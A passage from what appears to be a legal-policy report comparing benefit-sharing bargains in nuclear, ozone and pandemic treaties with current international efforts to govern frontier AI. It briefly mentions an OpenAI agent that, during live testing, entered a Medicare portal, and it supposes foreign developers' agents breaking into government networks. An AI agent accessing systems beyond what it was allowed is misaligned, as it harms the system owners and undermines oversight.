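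Payment becomes important when some states give something up and others get most of the benefit. Ukraine would have lost electricity, while its neighbours would have gained most of the safety. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unbalanced. Most of its parties renounce nuclear weapons while five keep them, so its negotiators had to offer the states renouncing them something in return.

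## When have benefits or international control been the price of a duty?

States have asked for something in return when a duty required them to give up or hand over something valuable and the arrangement could not work without them. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons received promises of technology and disarmament. India and China would not give up ozone-destroying chemicals until richer countries agreed to help pay for the change. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly flu virus because it could not get the vaccines made from them. These were political bargains. The separate argument that poorer countries have a legal right to such benefits, whether or not they bargain for them, has much less support in law.

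### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed replacing national nuclear programmes with a new international organisation that would have exclusive control of atomic power, from the raw materials to the running of power stations. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and refused. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) contrasts this plan with President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to the UN to spread nuclear materials and expertise widely, to states that promised not to seek the bomb. Four years later governments founded the IAEA, both to promote the technology and to check that countries used it peacefully. Under this arrangement, a country accepted international control as a condition of getting help with its own nuclear programme.

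The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made this exchange general. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, under Article III. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article V also offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours, but no country ever received any.

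The countries agreeing to forgo nuclear weapons had insisted on getting something in return. In 1965 the General Assembly called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented two years later mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries pressed until disarmament had its own article.

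Under the standard safeguards agreement, a country declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. They must also protect any commercial secrets they learn.

The system had a serious gap because it focused on what countries declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a state provides more information and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

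The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept inspections, although all five have opened some civilian sites under separate agreements. International control therefore falls mainly on the states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that copied this model exactly would require inspections in every country except those with frontier AI laboratories.

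### Was the nuclear price paid?

Complaints about Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty go back to 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales, especially of equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. Many developing countries think the exporters took back part of what they had promised. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had never joined the treaty. Countries that had renounced the bomb to get nuclear technology could reasonably ask why India was getting it while keeping its nuclear weapons.

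The IAEA's budget has a similar imbalance. Member states must pay assessed dues, which cover most inspection costs, but the fund for technical help depends on voluntary contributions.

On disarmament, Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. Seth Shelden, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, accuses the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies of "frustrating disarmament efforts". The complaint is fair but omits that the world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, so the total has fallen by more than four-fifths. But most of that reduction came after the Cold War, through agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

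The non-nuclear states also gave away much of their bargaining power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 they could have threatened not to renew it. Instead, they agreed to extend it indefinitely and received a set of disarmament principles, including the goal of a nuclear test ban, and a resolution on creating a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. States adopted the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone still does not exist.

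Brazil has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, which allows stricter inspections, and declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. A state that feels cheated may keep its original promise and still refuse stricter inspections that others later find necessary.

Ukraine fared worse after agreeing in 1994 to give up some 1,900 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In return it received reactor fuel, American money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived while Ukraine was still handing over the warheads, but it had none left to withhold when Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014.

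### The treaty after its 2026 review

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally review it every five years. At the 2026 review conference in New York, diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final document forward because he saw no consensus for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to end without a final document. The parties last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

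One major obstacle was a sentence in the draft that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that negotiators had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, compares this failure with the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, each of which he attributes to a single regional issue. If he is right, we can learn little from the failure about the treaty's basic bargain. But the draft was also losing much of its disarmament content. Negotiators dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference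 Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that Iran's mission to the UN warned that the treaty's future was at risk without meaningful disarmament. Iran had its own reasons for saying so, but many other countries share the complaint. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

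The treaty, which has 191 parties, stays in force even when they fail to agree on a document. Most of them probably stay for reasons other than technology or disarmament. Germany and Japan have American protection, and few governments want their neighbours to have the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, because they valued the weapon more than anything on offer. The promises of technology and disarmament helped to make the treaty acceptable, but they do not fully explain who joined or why they stay.

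### A fund for the ozone layer

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could wait an extra ten years.

India and China stayed out. They had more than a third of the world's people and few refrigerators, but planned to have many more. Building their new industries on CFCs could have undone much of what other countries achieved. Both argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should help pay for the substitutes, which a few Western companies controlled.

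The parties met this demand in London in June 1990. They replaced the required halving of CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000, kept the ten-year delay for developing countries, and created the Multilateral Fund. The fund started with $160 million for three years. Governments could add up to $80 million as more countries joined, intended mainly for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

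Money was probably not the only reason India and China joined the Montreal Protocol. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, so both risked losing export markets and access to the chemicals it controls. But the trade rules were already in the 1987 text, and neither country joined until the fund existed.

The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, not a share of profits. These are the extra costs to a developing country of meeting its obligations, such as replacing factory equipment. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group. Under Article 5, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" this money and the transfer of technology. A government that cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the other parties, who must decide what to do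 and may not start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

The sums were modest for a global industrial change. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production over the following decade. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that it has provided $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances and that the ozone layer is on course to recover.

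Paying states to comply did not rule out cheating, so independent measurement is still needed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down. KT Press describes a newer discrepancy between the emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, that countries report and the amounts that scientists infer from the atmosphere.

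Donors also have to keep paying. In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. They provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The protocol's expert panel estimated that the next three years would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Tehran Times' *MOP38* confirms that the parties adopted a new budget in Kigali in November 2026 but doesn't give the amount. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) puts it at $695 million. That would be little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, but the figure may be a misprint, since it has the same digits as the previous budget of $965 million.

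Even with a shortfall, this arrangement protects recipients more than the nuclear bargain protects non-nuclear states. Recipients can count the money, help decide how to spend it, and point to a specific failure if it does not arrive. Non-nuclear states have only a promise of negotiations, with no enforceable date or amount.

### Indonesia keeps its viruses

For decades countries had sent flu samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. Nobody paid for the samples, and the manufacturers owed the countries nothing. By early 2007 the H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Its government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia was unlikely to be able to buy enough of it in a pandemic, because rich countries could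 reserve most of the world's production in advance.

The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples. Her government argued that it had sovereign rights over viruses found in Indonesia, as it did over the country's other biological resources. This alarmed health officials abroad, who needed current samples to watch for dangerous mutations and keep vaccines up to date. Withholding the samples also put Indonesians at risk, but it forced other governments to negotiate.

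In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". The framework is not binding, but WHO signs binding contracts with companies that receive the viruses. A vaccine manufacturer has to choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also contribute a total of about $28 million a year. These payments have arrived, but no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the vaccines would be delivered, particularly if the government where a factory stands banned exports.

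The framework does not cover coronaviruses. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and companies abroad used it to design vaccines without owing anyone a share. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### An agreement nobody can sign yet

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. Article 12 creates a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and, again "on an equal footing", the benefits that result (The World and Japan Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices.

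This fixed share was one of the developing countries' main demands, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). The last dispute was over technology transfer. Some governments wanted it to stay strictly voluntary, while others wanted firmer obligations. The final wording calls for transfer "as mutually agreed". As with the seabed in 1994, governments were more willing to promise a share of the product than to make companies transfer the technology to produce it.

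Negotiators left the details of the pathogen system to an annex. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, governments can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts this annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but negotiators did not finish it in time.

The main dispute is over guarantees. Developed countries want rapid access to samples and data, in some versions without users having to identify themselves. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that they have resisted making every user sign an enforceable standard contract with WHO. Developing countries fear handing over the data and then having no enforceable claim to the vaccines. They have good reason to fight over the annex because, as the campaign group Third World Network points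 out, the rest of the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments.

Ramakrishnan (2026), also writing for Third World Network, reported in *WHO* that the September round was calm and brought some convergence but no consensus. The draft still carried a note that influenza, which has its own framework, might be excluded. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed on 2 November, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". The African group proposes that samples and data stay with countries or regions. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

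On 13 November governments reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Until the annex is finished, the agreement's safety duties are also on hold, including those to prevent and monitor outbreaks. Linking duties to benefits gave developing countries bargaining power that the non-nuclear states lost in 1995, but it also means a dispute over vaccine contracts can delay disease surveillance, which nearly everyone wants.

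### Are the benefits owed anyway?

The political claim about benefit-sharing is a prediction that governments will not join if they get nothing in return. The legal claim is that countries are entitled to the benefits even if they offer nothing for them. If the legal claim is correct, withholding the benefits is unlawful, and a rich state cannot properly offer them in exchange for a safety duty.

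The most direct legal basis is Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. It recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Suppose Kenya relied on this article to demand that Britain give Kenyan hospitals free use of a frontier model developed in London. Both countries are parties, so Article 2 requires each to take steps to realise the covenant's rights, including through international assistance and cooperation, as far as its resources allow. In a 2020 general comment on science, the UN committee that monitors the treaty urged developed states to help poorer ones benefit from scientific progress.

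Kenya would still face serious difficulties. The right belongs to people, who hold it primarily against their own government. The covenant sets no amount for the duty to assist and allows states to fulfil their obligations gradually, so Britain could support Kenyan universities or buy medical equipment and argue that it was cooperating. When governments discussed a complaints procedure for the covenant in 2005, several, including Britain, France and Canada, called international assistance an important moral obligation but denied that anyone was legally entitled to it. Their position is open to criticism because the treaty plainly mentions international assistance, but their opposition makes a general custom of compulsory sharing very hard to prove.

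A claim against the United States would be even weaker. The country signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 15.

The right has more force against a state that blocks access. If Britain stopped a Kenyan hospital from buying an ordinary diagnostic program that it could otherwise obtain, Britain would need a good justification. The danger of helping someone build a weapon could justify withholding a frontier model's weights, but it would hardly justify withholding a tool that reads X-rays. Article 15 may therefore limit how broadly states can restrict AI for safety reasons, even though it does not oblige them to give frontier models away.

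The other proposed basis is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which the states that did most to cause a shared problem and have the greatest means are expected to do more. States included the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration and that year's climate convention. Under Article 4(7) of the convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology.

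Developing countries can rely on that sentence because the parties wrote it into a treaty. The principle alone gives them less to rely on, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its climate opinion. At Rio, the United States declared that it accepted no international obligations or liabilities under this principle. The Montreal Protocol's parties similarly stated in Article 10 that their fund was without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental problems. They would have had little reason to add this if they thought they already owed such payments.

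For frontier AI, differentiated responsibilities would mainly mean heavier safety duties for the states where the leading developers work. This fits the duty of prevention, which already requires more of capable states. It gives less guidance on payment. China counts as a developing country under both the climate convention and the Montreal Protocol, so if an AI treaty borrowed their lists of countries, China could claim money for supervising its own laboratories despite being one of the leading AI powers.

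Countries have no general legal right to a share of the benefits. States owe benefits only where they have promised them in a treaty, and a country without such a promise has to negotiate for a share.

### Who could name a price

Many developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol before the fund existed. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988, and Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria followed that year. They too would have to give up cheap chemicals, and their only concession was extra time. Unlike these countries, India and China could have wrecked the protocol by staying out, so their refusal to join gave them the leverage to obtain the fund. It has also paid for projects in the smaller countries.

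In 2005 WHO's members, including Indonesia, adopted new International Health Regulations that require them to report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them but contain no benefit-sharing scheme. Two years later Indonesia demanded something in return for samples of a disease the regulations covered, because companies could use the samples to make products and sell them.

| Duty | What the state gives up or hands over | Could others manage without it? | Price |
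|---|---|---|---|
| Renounce nuclear weapons | The option of a powerful weapon | Not easily, since one new nuclear power can alarm a whole region | Technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| Phase out CFCs (India and China) | Cheap chemicals for a growing industry | No | A fund, on top of extra time |
| Phase out CFCs (smaller countries that joined by 1989) | The same chemicals, in smaller amounts | Yes, individually | Extra time only |
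| Send flu samples | Material for a commercial vaccine | No, for strains found only there | A share of vaccines, and annual payments |
| Report outbreaks | Information about a danger | No | None |

The last row shows that being indispensable is not enough to get a state paid for accepting a duty. Every country matters to an outbreak warning system, yet governments accepted the duty to report outbreaks without payment, as they had with nuclear accidents. Reporting can still hurt the country that does it. When South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa. A state that expects such treatment may want protection from it before it promises to report.

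Bargaining power also changes with technology. In the pandemic talks, some of the debate concerned whether manufacturers may be able to obtain a pathogen's genetic sequence without a sample from the country where it appeared. According to Cullinan, Pakistan replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it. That is true, but if companies can get most of what they need elsewhere, countries where new pathogens appear will find it harder to obtain benefits in return for access.

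## What have governments agreed and refused on frontier AI?

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI, which barely covers the development of frontier models, and a series of non-binding UN texts. The United States has refused to give any international body authority over AI. No leading AI state is on record as accepting that international law obliges it to supervise its developers, report their accidents or limit their training runs. There is therefore no customary rule specific to AI safety, although the older duty of prevention still applies where its own conditions are met.

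### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in Vilnius that September. Signing commits a state to very little until it ratifies, and the United States has not ratified. China has not signed. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

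Article 16 comes close to a duty to assess and supervise. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also consider whether to ban certain uses. But Article 3 excludes much of what matters for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

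If Britain ratified the convention and a London company began training a frontier model, the convention would impose no duties on Britain during the training run. If British intelligence agencies then bought the model, their use of it would also be exempt. The exception for testing is a more promising basis for duties, since it arguably covers an agent that a developer tests on the live internet, as OpenAI was doing when its agent entered the Medicare portal.

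A party can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Parties must exchange information where appropriate, but the convention sets no deadline for reporting accidents, no rule on model weights and no compute threshold. It leaves disputes to negotiation.

### Consensus at the UN, while it lasted

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

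The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed the text, which passed without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, a strongly worded request that covers the use of AI but not its development. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on closing the gap in access to AI, also by consensus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* describes both texts as non-binding and as evidence that the two rivals were cooperating on these first steps.

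In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding annex to a wider UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. In it they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025, again by consensus. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for China and the Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, and warned that their flexibility in the talks did not mean they had given up on capacity-building, meaning help with skills and equipment. The EU praised the panel's scientific independence.

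The panel's forty experts review existing research and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They cannot require a developer to hand over test results. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs produced a summary of the discussion, which is not an agreement between states. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the resolution encourages governments to support both bodies through voluntary contributions, and that the Assembly may decide their future when it reviews the compact in its 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

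The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI, and the UN has discussed military AI separately. In 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft encouraged states to share knowledge with developing countries but did not require it. The same frontier model can write software for a hospital or an army, so neither set of talks covers all its dangers.

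### Washington says no

The consensus broke in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

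The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of the experts had been opaque. In the Security Council in September, the US representative also rejected global governance of AI. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety.

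Lovelace objected to an institution, but she did not say that a state may let its companies harm other countries. A government can consistently deny the UN any authority over its laboratories while accepting that it must supervise them itself. The American statements are therefore good evidence against international control but much weaker evidence against the duty of prevention.

### The vote of 24 November 2026

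Nine months later, many of the allies who had voted for the panel voted against a resolution supporting it. Russia drafted the text, whose title expressed support for the panel and the dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic development, approved the resolution by 79 votes to 57.

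Russia's UN mission counted 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47. Abstentions do not count when the Assembly works out a majority, so the difference has no legal effect. On either figure, however, the states that voted against or abstained outnumbered those in favour.

The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI. It also stressed technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the needs of developing countries, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, adds that the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations. None of the provisions Russia publicised would require governments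 to test models, secure their weights or report accidents, so the vote is weak evidence of whether states would accept such duties.

### Was the quarrel about access to technology?

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments had resisted technology sharing and development assistance, and had used pretexts to delay a decision.

The opponents gave different reasons. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN digital process before that process had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. The United States complained that the draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others.

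Diplomats often present an unpopular objection as a procedural one, so these explanations need checking against other evidence. Some of that evidence comes from Chumakov himself, who said, according to РАПСИ, that other governments had accused Russia during the negotiations of creating parallel talks, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva session and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia removed the most contentious passages. The complaints evidently predated the day of the vote.

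Shortly before, nearly all of the 57 had let texts about technology for poorer countries pass. In July 2026 the Assembly voted 148 to 2 to adopt a declaration on cities that called for technology transfers to developing countries. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate criticized the technology transfers, among other things. In 2025 only Argentina and the United States voted against the Second Committee's resolution on information technology for development, according to a United Nations voting record.

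Access to technology was therefore a real part of the dispute for the United States, but procedure and probably the identity of the sponsors mattered more to most of the others. Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Qatar and China among the supporters, whose most likely common motive was a wish for better access to AI. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries had joined none of seven leading AI governance initiatives.

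Even so, developing countries were divided. Paraguay voted no. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked the committee to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

The argument over open-source technology deserves more attention than it got, because open models usually have published weights. A UN text that encouraged open models without excepting the most dangerous ones would widen access but also weaken control over weights. EconoTimes does not report the United States making this point. The United States' stated concern was equal treatment of technologies, not safety.

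The plenary Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. All UN members sit in both the committee and the plenary, so a committee vote is usually a good indication of the final one.

### The American and Chinese channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the other term. The governments planned another exchange by November.

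The disagreement over the name has some legal significance, because a government with a duty that applied to "super intelligence" could argue that none of its laboratories had built any yet. "AI" covers far too much, and officials could not tell from either term which incidents to report.

A text can bind states without being called a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they listed commitments, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. In an earlier case between Greece and Turkey, the Court examined a joint communiqué in the same way and found no commitment to submit the dispute to it.

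By that test, the September announcements look like political undertakings. The American and Chinese governments described their arrangement separately and in different words. They announced a way to report incidents but did not promise to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a much clearer commitment in 1971, when they undertook to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. If the American and Chinese governments have privately signed a more detailed text, it could bind them, though a secret text would not count towards customary international law.

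Using the channel could still create a legal obligation between the two governments if each reported incidents for several years and protested when the other stayed silent. The Court accepted in 1960, in a case about Portuguese passage across Indian territory, that two states can form a custom of their own. Both governments would have to regard the reports as legally required, and either could avoid this by stating in its reports that it sends them as a courtesy.

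### Models as national assets

In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. A government that decides which foreigners may use a company's model is treating the model as a national asset, as it would advanced radar. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had already issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

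Such measures are hard to reconcile with any claim that states already regard frontier models as the common heritage of mankind, since a state cannot restrict access to what belongs to everyone. They also show that governments can control access to model weights when they want to. This matters for due diligence as a legal basis for international duties, because a government that has kept a model from foreign customers will struggle to argue that it could not make the developer protect the same model from theft.

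However, they are poor evidence of a duty to secure model weights. According to CNews, Trump told the UN in September that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. A state that restricts access to a technology to keep its lead is pursuing its own advantage, and such practice does not help form customary international law.

### Two ideas for a new institution

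China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mills describes as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, particularly in developing countries. In October 2026 China also backed UN-centred rules and more cooperation on open-source AI in a document called the Xiong'an Vision. As described, the organisation would help countries use AI but would not license training runs or inspect laboratories, so China has not offered to put its own developers under international control either.

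Finland and Norway led a more demanding initiative in September. They and twenty other states declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", called for mandatory tests of frontier systems before release, and raised the possibility of a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mills reports that the United States, China and Britain did not sign.

In this record, the declaration comes closest to a group of governments demanding a specific safety duty. But its signatories were asking for a new rule, since a call for mandatory testing suggests that testing is not mandatory yet. They would have better supported the case for a customary duty by stating that general international law already requires home states to have dangerous models tested.

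### Has a custom formed?

The table applies the two-part test for custom, general practice and opinio juris, to the main safety duties.

| Possible duty | What governments have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notify incidents | The EU makes developers report serious incidents to its own regulator. The United States and China announced a channel | An accepted obligation to tell other states |
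| Consult | Governments have held summits and the Global Dialogue | Any sign that they think they must attend |
| Share safety information | The UN panel reviews existing research | An obligation to disclose what is not yet public |
| Assess and supervise | The EU, China and some US states have laws on parts of this | American federal practice, and opinio juris |
| Secure weights | The EU requires protection, and the United States has used access controls | A motive other than domestic safety or advantage |
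| Limit training | No leading AI state has set a ceiling | Both practice and opinio juris |

The EU's AI Act is the best example of state practice so far. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. But the EU legislated under its own treaties, largely to regulate its own market, and did not claim that international law required it or other countries to adopt such rules.

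American practice has moved in the other direction. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to give the federal government the safety test results of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his later orders have concentrated on removing obstacles to AI development. Other governments would have had good reason to protest if they believed that customary law required such reporting, but there is no sign that any did. Customary law does not yet require it, given this lack of protest and the fact that so many leading developers are based in the United States.

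Requiring states to say that they act from international obligation may ask too much, since they rarely explain their laws that way and a court may infer opinio juris from a consistent pattern of conduct. That inference is reasonable when the conduct would make little sense without a sense of obligation. If a government reported its own laboratory's accident to a rival, at some harm to its reputation, that would be quite good evidence that it felt obliged to. Laws on domestic model testing are weaker evidence because governments have more obvious motives for passing them.

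A duty to supervise AI agents might form within a few years if the EU, Britain, China and the United States all began to protest when a foreign developer's agent broke into their networks, and addressed the protest to the developer's government rather than to the company.

### How could a court be asked?

A state that wants a judgment against another government first needs that government's consent. More than seventy states have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, generally with exceptions. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none in force. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not give the Court jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties take a dispute to the Court only if they both agree.

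In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three, finding no legal dispute to decide because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear to each government beforehand. The judges split evenly in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Britain then narrowed its acceptance of jurisdiction to exclude most similar claims.

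A government planning a case about frontier AI should therefore write to the developer's home state first, identify the duty and the developer, and give that state time to answer. Australia's complaint to OpenAI about the Medicare portal would not have been enough.

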